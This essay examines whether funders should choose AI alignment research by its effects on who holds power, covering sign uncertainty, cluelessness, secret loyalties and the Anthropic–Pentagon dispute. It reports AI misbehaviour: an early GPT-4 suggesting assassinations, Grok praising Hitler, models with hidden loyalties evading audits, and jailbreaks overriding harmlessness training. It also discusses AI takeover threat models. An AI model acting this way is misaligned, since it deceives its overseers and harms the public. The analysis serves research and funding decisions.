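# Sign Uncertainty and Cluelessness as Objections to Choosing AI Research by Its Effects on Who Holds Power

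## Choosing alignment research by its effects on who holds power

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Governments, foundations and AI companies fund it, largely out of fear that a capable system with goals of its own would do great harm. Some researchers also worry that progress in alignment may shift power towards the few companies and governments that direct the most capable systems, since a system that reliably follows orders serves whoever gives them. If that is right, a funder choosing between two alignment projects should ask, among other things, who would gain or lose power if each succeeded. Critics think this question has no usable answer and that funders do better to ignore it.

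### Aligned with whom?

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) sorts competing definitions of alignment into three clusters. Minimal definitions require only that a system act on the intentions of a particular person or organisation, such as its developer or user. Maximal definitions require that it produce morally good outcomes. The third cluster defines alignment by the disasters it prevents. The paper's example of a minimal definition comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2018 that a system is aligned with an operator H when it is "trying to do what H wants it to do". Researchers call this minimal notion intent alignment. A system that tries to do what its operator wants, but fails because it misunderstands them, still counts as aligned in this sense.

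Under the definition, H could be anyone and could want anything. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes the same point with the question "aligned to what?", and argues that human intentions and values do not fix one unchanging target. Guest and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's model GPT-4, which was trained first to be as helpful as possible to users, and only afterwards to refuse harmful requests. When an outside tester posed as a radical bent on slowing AI progress, the early version suggested assassinating leaders of the field and named them, so in one sense it was very well aligned with its user.

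Alignment remains unsolved even in the minimal sense. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (November 2026) reports that the leading companies have yet to find a clear method for training models that reliably do what their developers intend, and that evaluators find it increasingly hard to tell misaligned systems from aligned ones. There is still plenty of alignment work to fund, and the dispute is over which research directions (lines of technical work that a funder can support or a researcher can join) should be funded first.

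A controller is anyone who directs an AI system. In *Position*, a paper on the misuse of alignment methods, Ball and Hackemann (2026) name two kinds of controller with large-scale influence: companies, which shape models directly by training them, and governments, which mostly act on the companies through law. An overseer is anyone who can check a controller, such as a court, regulator or independent auditor. Some bodies are both; for example, a government may regulate one company's models while its army runs another's.

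The Future of Life Institute's grant programme page, *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, names several forms of power: a decisive share of the world's resources, control over what information people receive, and a firm grip on political authority. A power effect is a change that research causes in who can impose decisions on others and who can check them. Distributional reasoning means choosing between research directions partly by their expected power effects. A funder who reasons this way also considers accidents, cost and the applicants' competence.

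### Bostrom's idea, with power in place of danger

This reasoning has a well-known precursor in the idea of differential technological development. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argued that if a technology has large commercial potential, somebody somewhere will probably build it despite a ban, and with some technologies a single breach could be fatal. But people can influence how fast various technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. He therefore advised trying to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

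Distributional reasoning keeps this structure but changes the sorting rule. A funder assumes that somebody will find most alignment techniques sooner or later, so a grant mainly changes when a technique arrives and what arrives before it. The funder brings forward work that helps overseers or spreads control more widely, and leaves to others work that mainly strengthens a controller. The order can matter a great deal. If auditors have a good test for hidden behaviour before a government hands its administration to AI systems, they can make passing the test a condition of the handover, but if the test arrives five years later, they may have no way to insist on it.

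The original idea already included judgements about power. Bostrom counted work that advances attack and defence equally as neutral, except when it is done by countries "we identify as responsible", because it would increase their lead over potential enemies. Nielsen adds that even neutral developments shift power within a society towards the people who build and understand technology. He also doubts that the category of protective technologies is sharp enough to guide long-range funding, since well-informed people disagree about what belongs in it. He settles for caution and regular re-evaluation by independent judges, though he is drawn to the view that such foresight is foolish and that one should respond to imminent problems instead.

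### From a technique to a change in power

Research shifts power only if each step in a causal chain holds. Researchers must find a technique that certain actors can use. Using it must give those actors more control over how an AI system behaves, and that control must improve their position relative to other people.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) discusses a family of techniques for learning from feedback. In the best-known form, people compare and rate a model's answers. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and then adjust the original model until its answers score well with the reward model. In a variant called constitutional AI, a language model supplies the feedback, guided by a written list of principles. The procedure is the same whatever the raters prefer or whatever the principles are. As Ball and Hackemann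 point out, a company can steer a model towards its own views by picking raters for their politics or rewriting the principles, using the same method that others use to stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb.

Who can use a technique depends on the access it requires. Ball and Hackemann compare the points at which a developer can shape a model. Filtering training data requires control of the whole training process, high expertise and enormous computing resources, and it changes what the model learns in the first place. Adjusting a finished model with feedback requires access to its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and moderate to high resources. The changes persist, although further training can remove them. Hidden instructions and output filters require few resources and little skill, but they change only the model's surface behavior. Publishing a technique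 therefore does not by itself spread the power it confers, since very few people who read a paper on filtering training data could apply it to a frontier model.

There is some evidence of how people use alignment techniques for control. Ball and Hackemann describe how Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, his company's model, and how the model later promoted claims of a white genocide in South Africa, apparently because of a change to its hidden instructions. This control was crude. After some of the updates, which included an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", the model also praised Hitler. They also report that China's internet regulator requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions for testing whether a model's answers are "safe", along with 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political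 ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. These cases show that those who control models use alignment methods for political ends, but not how much power anyone gained by doing so.

That last link is the hardest to establish. Ball and Hackemann point out that generative AI has a growing audience and few suppliers. In a six-country survey they cite, weekly use rose from 18% of respondents in 2024 to 34% in 2025. They also report the objections that a government bent on censorship can ban the models it dislikes, as China has done with Western ones, and that courts and constitutions in liberal democracies limit what controllers can get away with. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that AI can shift power among people even when it behaves exactly as its operators intend. But it holds that concentration alone does not establish a catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one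 has to explain how the influence turns harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

One such explanation concerns labour. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, observes that big undertakings have always needed many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Those people have to find the undertaking at least tolerable, which limits what any leader can do. A small group with a large AI workforce would not need to convince anyone. In the extreme case, it could seize a state without winning over any soldiers, if the army's AI systems obeyed it. All of this assumes that the AI workforce does what its directors want, which is what alignment research tries to achieve.

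### Takeover by AI, or misuse by people

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung analyze the tension at length for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI superior to humans in all or virtually all cognitive capacities. A misaligned AGI with enough ability has a reason to take power and resources from humanity, because they help with almost any goal. If the AGI is aligned, it pursues its operators' goals, whatever those are, and operators with a monopoly on such systems could subdue everyone else. This second danger seems to require alignment, because people cannot carry out a long plan with a system they cannot rely on.

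They do not call this an inescapable dilemma. Let A be the group whose goals the system shares. Any part of A can then use the system for its own benefit and against everyone outside A. If A includes every being whose interests count morally, no one is outside it, and the danger of misuse no longer follows from the meaning of "aligned". Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned enough not to seize power but still too unreliable for a would-be tyrant to use. Alignment might also do little to prevent a takeover yet be enough for one disastrous act of misuse. So whether there is a trade-off in practice is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between techniques.

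Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry about learning from feedback because it makes models more helpful and honest, and therefore more useful to someone with dangerous aims. Developers also train models to be harmless to counter this, but users keep finding prompts that get around that training, and a small amount of further training can overwrite it. Writing such a prompt requires only ordinary access to the model, while retraining the model requires at least a service through which the company lets customers adjust it. The model's designers can do both at will, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call misuse by designers the most straightforward scenario, whether the designers act for themselves or under pressure from a government.

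Their other main example is representation engineering. Researchers identify the patterns of activity inside a model that represent a concept such as honesty, then insert those patterns to steer the model's behavior. The same procedure can make a model less honest. The procedure requires access to the model's internal activity, so for now only designers can use it, unless somebody publishes or steals the weights.

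Robustness research tries to keep a system's behaviour stable when inputs are strange or hostile, and does not aim to change what the system pursues. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see no comparably direct path from this work to catastrophic misuse, and if it succeeded, it could prevent misuse through hostile prompts. They note in a footnote that nobody could redirect a perfectly robust system, which would be bad if its goals were wrong from the start.

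They conclude that some influential techniques, to the extent that they work, probably do raise the chance of catastrophic misuse, "although the matter is necessarily speculative". They examined only a few techniques, and they rightly concede that nobody can reliably predict which practices will be common in so young a field in a few years. Their evidence concerns how the techniques work and who can access them, which supports the early links of the chain much better than the last one. It suggests that the techniques raise the risk, but not by how much, and a funder comparing two grants needs at least a rough idea of the size.

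Defenders of ordinary alignment research can reply that a takeover by AI would concentrate power more completely than any human dictatorship. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung themselves describe it as the loss of humanity's control over its own future, and the Future of Life Institute lists a world with no human in charge among the outcomes its programme is meant to prevent. A technique that makes takeover less likely therefore helps preserve the power of nearly everyone, and counting only what the controllers of AI gain leaves out what may be its largest effect.

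How far this reply goes depends on how bad a human takeover would be compared with an AI takeover. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, an online post about small groups seizing power with AI, notes that someone who thinks a human takeover is only a tenth as bad has to watch closely how any measure against coups affects the risk from AI itself. Suppose a technique lowers the probability of AI takeover by t and raises the probability of human takeover by h, and suppose a human takeover is r times as bad. Other effects aside, the technique reduces expected harm when t is greater than r × h. If r is one tenth, the technique could add nearly ten percentage points of human takeover risk for every point of AI takeover risk it removed and still reduce expected harm. *AI-enabled coups* suggests that one person ruling the world might be worse than AI takeover. That would put r above 1, and the technique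 would then have to remove more than one point of AI takeover risk for every point of human takeover risk it added. Nobody has measured t or h for any technique.

Some measures reduce the risks of both AI misalignment and human misuse, so they require no trade-off between the two. Both the post and 80,000 Hours single out alignment audits, which make it harder for anyone, human or AI, to tamper with a system's objectives unnoticed. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect measures that slow the race between developers to reduce both risks too. Distributional reasoning can help choose between research directions only when they differ in whom they strengthen.

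### Removing the fear of losing control

Alignment research could also shift power by making people less afraid to use AI to seize it, even if the research gives no one a new tool. 80,000 Hours suggests that power might stay distributed partly because people who would otherwise attempt a power grab may hold back for fear that the AI could turn on them. Guest and colleagues argue that malicious actors will be less willing to use a system prone to catastrophic accidents, and that better alignment removes this deterrent.

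An autocrat who wrongly believes a safety method works will be as bold as one who is right, so even failed research could embolden an autocrat to attempt a seizure of power that ends in a loss of control. The size of this effect depends on how many actors now hold back out of fear, because those who would press ahead regardless cannot become much bolder. Both sources argue from incentives, and neither identifies anyone whom this fear has stopped, so a funder should probably give the effect less weight than a technique's direct usefulness to its controllers.

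### Advice to funders, and one funder's programme

In December 2023, Guest and colleagues advised what they call public-interest institutions (governments, international organisations and philanthropic foundations) on which alignment research to fund. Alignment work makes AI systems both safer and more useful, and companies already have strong reasons to pay for usefulness. Guest and colleagues therefore recommended that these institutions first fund the work that reduces risk most relative to the usefulness it adds, such as detecting when a system behaves in a novel way or building deliberately misaligned models to study them. Otherwise, a grant may only pay for work that a company would have done anyway.

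They then described four problems that could make well-meant alignment work increase large-scale risks. The relative progress problem arises when the work speeds up AI capabilities more than safeguards, for example because a more useful product brings in money for training its successor. The false sense of security problem arises when people come to think a system, or AI in general, is safer than it is. The dangerous valley problem arises when partial success makes a system safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it, while it still imposes more risk on society than it is worth. The bad principal problem is the one about power. If the party with whom a system is aligned, its principal, wants to misuse the system, better alignment helps that party do so. Their example was a totalitarian government that uses AI for mass surveillance and entrenches itself.

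They listed the bad principal problem last of the four, roughly in order of how much harm they expected from each, though they did not attempt a rigorous ranking. To address it, they wanted governments to keep malicious actors away from large computing clusters and developers to guard model weights. They also wanted limits on publishing the weights of the most powerful models, and criminal penalties for misuse. These remedies would let the research go ahead and restrict who could exploit it, whereas distributional reasoning would choose different research. But they also told funders to ask how much each project might increase risk through any of the four problems, which makes the character of the principal part of the choice. They were confident that funders could contain the problems well enough for alignment work to be very beneficial overall. Ball and Hackemann, writing in 2026 with much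 more evidence of political misuse, do not want alignment research stopped either. They ask for transparency, competition between models, and researchers who think about who else might use their methods.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has since funded work aimed directly at the distribution of power. It offered up to $4 million for projects against AI-driven power concentration, held application rounds in 2024, and funded 13 projects, ranging from technical work to investigative journalism. One recipient will commission research on safeguards that survive tampering in models with published weights. Another is building a system that lets news organisations and other data owners keep control of their data and earn a payment for each query. The institute said it would probably reject projects that equate democratisation with making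 AI capabilities widely available, and projects likely to transfer power to AI systems themselves.

Applicants also had to explain, in no more than 200 words, what impact they expected on AI-enabled power concentration. Applying therefore required a forecast of effects on who holds power, and such a forecast may be unreliable. Funding in this area is still small. As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public grant round on the subject, a $4 million programme.

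### Two imaginary grants

Suppose a foundation is weighing two grant applications. Grant A would fund research that makes models follow their operators' instructions more exactly. Grant B would fund tools that let outsiders detect hidden loyalties in models.

Grant A is a straightforward case of intent alignment. Any company or ministry that trains its own models could use the results immediately. Their customers would get better service, and accidents would probably become rarer. If the method still worked in much more capable systems, it might also make AI takeover less likely. Controllers would gain a more dependable tool, but overseers would gain little, except where they run AI systems of their own.

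Grant B concerns secret loyalties. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* says a model has one when somebody has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this. Secret loyalties range from a fixed trigger that sets off a fixed action to a model that decides for itself when and how to help its hidden principal. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues and summarised by Forethought, reports that proof-of-concept versions can already be trained into models with published weights, and that they escape audits in which the tester sees only inputs and outputs. The paper also mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Kwon and colleagues call for technical defences because the public cannot scrutinise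 and object to a secret loyalty as it can to one in a company's published rules.

In *AuditBench*, an early example of such work, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviours, trained them not to admit to these behaviours, and gave an AI investigator various tools to uncover them. The most effective tools used auxiliary models to generate many different prompts for the model being tested. Success varied greatly with how the models were trained. Behaviours taught through synthetic documents were easier to uncover than those taught through demonstrations, and better training against confession made behaviours harder to uncover. A tool that works on such test models might therefore fail against a determined adversary. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which trains frontier models, so a tool that overseers need may well come from a controller.

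A foundation that chooses grants by their effects on who holds power would lean towards grant B, because it strengthens overseers without making AI more obedient to whoever controls it. A foundation that fears AI takeover most might lean towards grant A, although a tool that finds a model's hidden loyalty to a person could also reveal the model's own hidden goals.

Critics answer that nobody can trace a research grant's effects far enough to know even which way it will shift power. Grant A might help regulators by making their own AI systems do what they ask, and grant B might teach people who build secret loyalties into AI systems to hide them better. The critics say that a foundation that insists on choosing grants by their effects on power will therefore either never decide or invent a justification for a decision it has already made.

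## Sign uncertainty: not knowing whether an effect helps or harms

The critics' objection concerns sign uncertainty, which means not knowing whether an effect is good or bad on balance, as opposed to not knowing its size. A funder who knows that a grant will spread power, but not how far, can still prefer it to doing nothing, while one who cannot tell whether it will spread or concentrate power lacks that reason. People easily mistake milder kinds of doubt for sign uncertainty.

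### Doubts that leave the sign alone

Suppose estimates of a grant's benefit run from 1 unit to 1,000. Every estimate is positive, so the grant is worth making if it is cheap enough. Uncertainty about size leads to uncertainty about sign only when a grant has both good and harmful effects. If a grant does a known amount of good and an unknown amount of harm, its net effect could be positive or negative, even though the funder knows the sign of each effect.

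A project can also have widely spread outcomes but a clearly positive average. Suppose a project has a 70% chance of averting 10 units of harm and a 30% chance of causing 5. On average it averts 7 units and causes 1.5, a net gain of 5.5, so the funder knows it is a good bet without knowing how it will turn out. Nearly any research might backfire, and that alone is no objection to funding it. The funder has a problem when nobody can defend the 30% figure. If the chance of harm could as easily be 10% or 80%, the average ranges from +8.5 to −2, turning negative once the chance of harm exceeds two in three. Philosophers model this situation with ranges of probability instead of single numbers.

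Two funders can also agree on every forecast and still reach opposite conclusions about whether a grant helps or harms, because they disagree about which outcome is worse. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told Qureshi in a December 2025 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast that some people would definitely rather have the US government as dictator of the world than Google, and others would definitely prefer Google. A grant that moves power from companies to the state will look good to the first group and bad to the second. As Hadshar describes them, those who prefer Google think governments are inefficient and badly motivated, while those who prefer the government value representation and believe that the checks on governments are sturdier than those on companies. The strength of those checks is largely a question of fact, so more evidence would settle some of the disagreement,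 though probably not all.

### Three signs, two grants

Doubt about sign can concern three different quantities. The first is the grant's effect on power, which is positive or negative depending on whether the grant makes a power grab more or less likely. The second is the grant's total effect, whose sign determines whether the grant is better than nothing. The third is the difference between two grants' total effects, whose sign determines which grant to choose. A funder can be unsure of the sign of a grant's effect on power and still be sure that the grant does good overall. A funder can also be sure that two grants both do good without knowing which does more.

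The foundation's two applications, grant A for more obedient models and grant B for tools that detect hidden loyalties, show how this happens. All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose an AI takeover would do 100 units of harm and a human power grab 80. A change of one percentage point in the probability of a takeover then changes expected harm by 1 unit, and the same change in the probability of a power grab changes it by 0.8 units.

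| Illustrative figures | Grant A | Grant B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the chance of takeover (percentage points) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Change in the chance of a power grab (percentage points) | −0.10 to +0.40 | −0.20 to +0.05 |
| Total effect (units) | +0.28 to −0.12 | +0.26 to +0.06 |

Grant A's effect on takeover adds 0.20 units. If the grant also makes a power grab 0.10 points less likely, perhaps because regulators get more dependable AI systems of their own, that adds 0.08 units and brings the total to +0.28. If it makes a power grab 0.40 points more likely, that subtracts 0.32 units and the total is −0.12. The total changes sign when the increase passes 0.25 points, since 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. The foundation therefore doesn't know the sign of A's power effect or of A's total.

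Grant B's effect on takeover is worth only 0.10 units. Its power effect adds 0.16 units at best, for a total of +0.26, and subtracts 0.04 at worst, for a total of +0.06. The foundation does not know whether B makes a power grab more or less likely, but on these figures B does more good than harm either way. Proving that nobody can predict the direction of B's power effect would therefore not show that B is a bad or even doubtful grant.

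It is still unclear whether B is better than A. If A does as well as it can and B as badly as it can, A comes out 0.22 units ahead. In the reverse case, A comes out 0.38 units behind. These opposite extremes could well occur together. If the people who control AI are the main danger, A helps them most and B restrains them most. If they are not, A may do little harm and B little good. But if the same conditions push both power effects up or down together, A ranges from 0.02 units better than B to 0.18 worse, and the foundation could choose B with little risk of a serious mistake. To compare two grants, a funder needs to know how wide their ranges are and what would push each grant to the ends of its range.

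The general rule comes from the earlier comparison of t, the fall in the probability of takeover, with h, the rise in the probability of a power grab. If a takeover costs T and a power grab costs G, the total effect is t × T − h × G, which is positive when

h < t × T / G

The right-hand side is the threshold, which is 0.25 points for grant A and 0.125 for grant B. The sign of the total is unknown only if the threshold lies within the range of plausible values for h. Grant A's threshold lies within its range, while grant B's is well above the top of its range. Any other benefits, worth o units, raise the threshold by o / G. Grant A is better than grant B when A's h exceeds B's by less than the difference in t multiplied by T / G, which is 0.125 points here.

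So a funder does not need a good estimate of h, only good reason to think it falls on one side of the threshold. The threshold depends partly on the funder's values. Grant A is positive across its whole range for someone who thinks a power grab is less than half as bad as a takeover, while grant B's range includes negative totals only if a power grab is more than twice as bad. The threshold also depends on t, which the example treats as known. If B cut the chance of takeover by less than 0.04 points instead of 0.10, its sign would be in doubt too. Nobody has measured t for any real technique, so B's sign is less certain than the example suggests.

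### Technologies that people sort both ways

In practice, whether an effect helps or harms depends on some fact about the world. Nielsen gives five examples of technologies that some people consider obviously protective and others obviously dangerous. In each case, it is possible to name a fact that determines which it is.

A second-strike force consists of nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. It lets one country devastate another, but it is meant to deter others from attacking first. Nielsen suggests that the balance between threat and deterrence may depend on the country's institutions, its doctrine on the use of force, its relations with other countries and how easily it could use the same weapons for a first strike. Engineers can judge the last of these from the weapons. Doctrine is harder to know, because a government can publish one and follow another,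 or leave office.

Many analysts argued that Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, known as "Star Wars", would do harm, though it seems plainly defensive. They thought it would make the United States less vulnerable to retaliation, and so more likely to strike first. It might also have provoked the Soviet Union into acting rashly. Whether the shield would help or harm depended on how the two governments would behave once it existed, which no test of the shield could reveal. Diplomats and spies could gather hints, but the best evidence would come only after the decision.

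Brain-computer interfaces might amplify human thinking enough to put people on a more equal footing with very capable AI, or they might let companies and governments influence or even dominate the people who use them. Whether they help or harm depends largely on who can send signals into the device and whether the user can refuse them. Someone funding the basic research could not know this years in advance, although an inspector could check it in a finished product and a legislature might later settle it by law.

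Nielsen thinks vaccines are clearly protective overall. But a government that denies a vaccine to one group turns it into a weapon against that group, and a state planning biological warfare could vaccinate its own side first. A developer with such plans would conceal them. It is easier to find out who receives the doses, and a funder can partly control this by attaching conditions to the money.

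Many people see geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, as a possible remedy for global warming. Bostrom warned in 2019 against forms of it that would let individuals drastically alter the climate on their own. Alan Robock, an expert on particles in the upper atmosphere, has pointed to other dangers, including disruption of the Indian monsoon and the food supply that depends on it. The two most important questions are how few people could carry out the scheme by themselves and how it would affect rainfall. Researchers can learn a good deal about both before anyone deploys anything, using cost studies for the first and climate models for the second.

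Opinion about whether a technology helps or harms can also reverse without new evidence about it. As Nielsen recounts, Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence as a technology worth promoting, partly because it would speed up defences against dangerous nanotechnology. The paper also listed surveillance as a way to reduce risk. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call work on superintelligence protective, and he expects surveillance to increase risk by default. He wonders how far such judgements depend on whichever danger is most discussed at the time, which in 2002 was nanotechnology. A funder should be suspicious of a confident judgement about a technology's sign when it matches the current worry.

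### When a check on one actor frees another

Hadshar worries that some measures against power grabs only shift the probability from one actor to another. In her main example, which is close to grant B, audits for secret loyalties might stop a company from staging a coup but also weaken companies as a check on the government. She imagines a well-intentioned company that hides a loyalty in its models so that it can deactivate them if the government tries to use them to seize power. An audit that exposed the loyalty would remove that safeguard. Hadshar makes the same point about government oversight of AI companies, which could prevent a coup by a company but make abuse by officials easier.

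Grant B's range could arise in this way. Suppose its tools make a power grab by a company 0.20 points less likely and a power grab by a government 0 to 0.25 points more likely. The net change then ranges from −0.20 to +0.05 points, and its sign changes when the increase for governments exceeds 0.20. Adding the two changes also treats both kinds of power grab as equally bad, which many people would dispute.

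The sign depends on whether a company would more often use hidden control of its models to stop a seizure of power or to carry one out. Nobody can learn this from companies' stated intentions, and past cases help little because the relevant systems do not exist yet. But Hadshar's scenario works only if the company means well, keeps its secret, recognises the moment to act and has a mechanism that works. A company that wanted its models to refuse unlawful orders could also say so publicly, and an audit would then not remove that safeguard. The scenario justifies asking who will get the auditing tools, though a funder should not treat it as likely. If only the executive can use the tools, they may well strengthen it, but if courts, legislators and independent auditors can examine the government's models as well as companies' models, the tools restrain both sides. The foundation can find out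 who will have access before it pays, and can write the access terms into the grant.

In her written profile for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar lists alignment audits among measures that power-seekers would find relatively hard to misuse, unlike detailed descriptions of how a small group might take over. This is consistent with the worry in the interview, because a tool that is nearly useless to one plotter can still disable something that would have stopped another.

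The profile also notes that less concentration may not always mean less danger. A sole AI developer would have no competitors pressing it to skimp on safety, so takeover might become less likely. If only one actor had dangerous capabilities, terrorists would find it harder to use them for biological weapons. But the struggle to become that one actor could make everyone more reckless. 80,000 Hours considers the net effect unclear. In the formula, h and t are therefore linked, and a grant that makes a power grab less likely might thereby make takeover more likely. Much depends on how much competition contributes to developers' carelessness. Researchers could study that now, for instance by comparing how thoroughly companies test their models with and without a rival close behind.

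### Spreading power and spreading danger

Some critics charge that most work against concentration of power does net harm, because it spreads technologies whose dangerous uses nobody can adequately defend against. Bostrom had a similar fear about nanotechnology in the passage that Nielsen discusses. He argued that once many parties share a technology, stopping its further spread is extremely hard, so defences should be in place before many independent powers have offensive capabilities.

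This charge is strongest against proposals to share powerful models widely. It is much weaker against whistleblower protection, or rules that make companies disclose what their models can do, because these spread information about AI systems but little of the capability itself. 80,000 Hours proposes sharing the best capabilities widely only where this is safe, and otherwise with several trusted parties, such as Congress and auditors. Some tools fall in between. Hadshar notes that software that helps citizens coordinate would also help people who want to stage a coup.

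Whether sharing a model helps or harms depends on whether its safeguards hold and whether defenders can use a new capability before attackers do. Testers can examine the safeguards before release, but people now easily strip them from models with published weights, which suggests that future safeguards may fail too. Whether defenders will act first is harder to judge in advance and probably differs from one capability to another. A wrong guess would also be hard to correct, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. This objection applies less to Grant B than to most projects, because a method for finding hidden loyalties does not make anyone's model more capable.

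### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US government brought the question of who checks whom before two American courts. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024, on terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon began demanding permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out this history.

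One can read Anthropic's influence over its models as private power. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over the military's operational decisions. In a statement for the America First Policy Institute, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected to a vendor that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". One can also read that influence as a check on the state. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions, but argued that AI can undermine democratic values in a narrow set of cases.

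Which reading fits better depends largely on what the company can do to a model once the military has it. A Pentagon memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, which would give an unelected company power over military operations. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not do this. Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model or see what the military asks it, and a new version has to pass testing by the Pentagon and outside cloud providers before it replaces the old one. The two prohibitions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It could refuse other terms, but Hegseth himself said that the Pentagon had many other vendors. In August the court ruled the government's measures unlawful, partly because they punished the company for its public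 criticism.

In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law, by two votes to one. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed models. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". The majority also took seriously the possibility that overly constrained models could shut down and cause operations to fail, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court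 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In November the government urged the court to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

The two courts applied different laws, so their rulings do not simply contradict each other. Together, they separate how much control a developer keeps after delivery from what it trained into the model beforehand, and a funder would want to know both. Sworn evidence about how the Pentagon installs and runs the models was enough to answer the first question, but the second is much harder to find out. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) quotes government lawyers' argument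 in July that AI models are "staggeringly enormous and opaque". The California court replied, in effect, that the government had never explained in its record why testing before deployment would not be enough.

Grant B would pay for better tests of this kind. A vendor could use them to show that it had hidden nothing, which would remove one reason for a government to blacklist it. The same tests would let a government rely on commercial models without trusting the companies that make them, which would weaken whatever restraint those companies exert. Either result is possible, and the foundation could better judge which is more likely by finding out who would run the tests and on whose models. It would still have to decide whether a company should be able to refuse a lawful military use at all, and people who agree on all the technical facts disagree about that.

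## Cluelessness and the argument for leaving power effects out

Many critics of distributional reasoning think such hard cases are typical, and that funders should ignore effects whose direction is unknown. Philosophers call this kind of ignorance cluelessness. They have debated it for decades, mostly in relation to charity, and their arguments support the critics less than one might expect.

### The old lady and the bednets

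In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that people cannot choose actions by their consequences, because nearly all of those consequences are hidden from them. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) illustrates the point with a story that the priest Max Tremmel told about Johann Kühberger, his predecessor at Passau cathedral. As a boy, Kühberger supposedly saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. Rescuing a drowning child seems like a safe way to do good, but this rescue may have led to millions of deaths.

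*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) explains why the distant effects of an action don't usually fade. Helping an old lady across the road causes a few seconds' delay for her, the helper and the people they pass. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds changes which child it is. Everything that child goes on to do is then a consequence of the help. The actual effects don't cancel out either. If each one adds or subtracts one unit at random, the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of their number, so 10,000 effects leave a total that is on average about 80 units from zero. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping the old lady will turn out better than not helping her.

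She thinks this is harmless, because a sensible person goes by expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. For every story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping does. The two cancel in expectation, leaving the benefit to the old lady. This is a case of simple cluelessness, in which one has no more reason to expect the unforeseen effects to favour one option than the other.

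Lenman had objected that such reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. This principle can give contradictory probabilities. If you know nothing about the books on a shelf and someone is about to take one, dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" gives red a probability of one half, while listing ten colours gives it one tenth. Greaves replies that this refutes only an unrestricted version of the principle, and that people rely on some restricted version whenever they call a coin toss even or interpret a medical trial. The stories about the old lady mirror each other exactly, so they are as clearly equal in probability as heads and tails, and their effects cancel.

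Her example of complex cluelessness is a charity that hands out bednets against malaria. Evaluators count the child deaths that the nets prevent. But saving children also changes the size of the population, which could go up or down because parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer. People also disagree about whether a larger population would be good. And free nets from foreign donors may weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care themselves. There are specific reasons on both sides and no principled way to weigh them. The arguments that the world has too many people are not mirror images of the arguments that it has too few, so we can't simply assume that they cancel out.

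A research grant involves both kinds of ignorance. Grants A and B will each change some people's journeys home and therefore which children are born, and those effects cancel in expectation. Grant A would also give companies more obedient models and regulators more dependable ones. These are specific reasons that point in opposite directions, so power effects belong in the same class as the effects of the bednets.

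### Ranges of probability and what they permit

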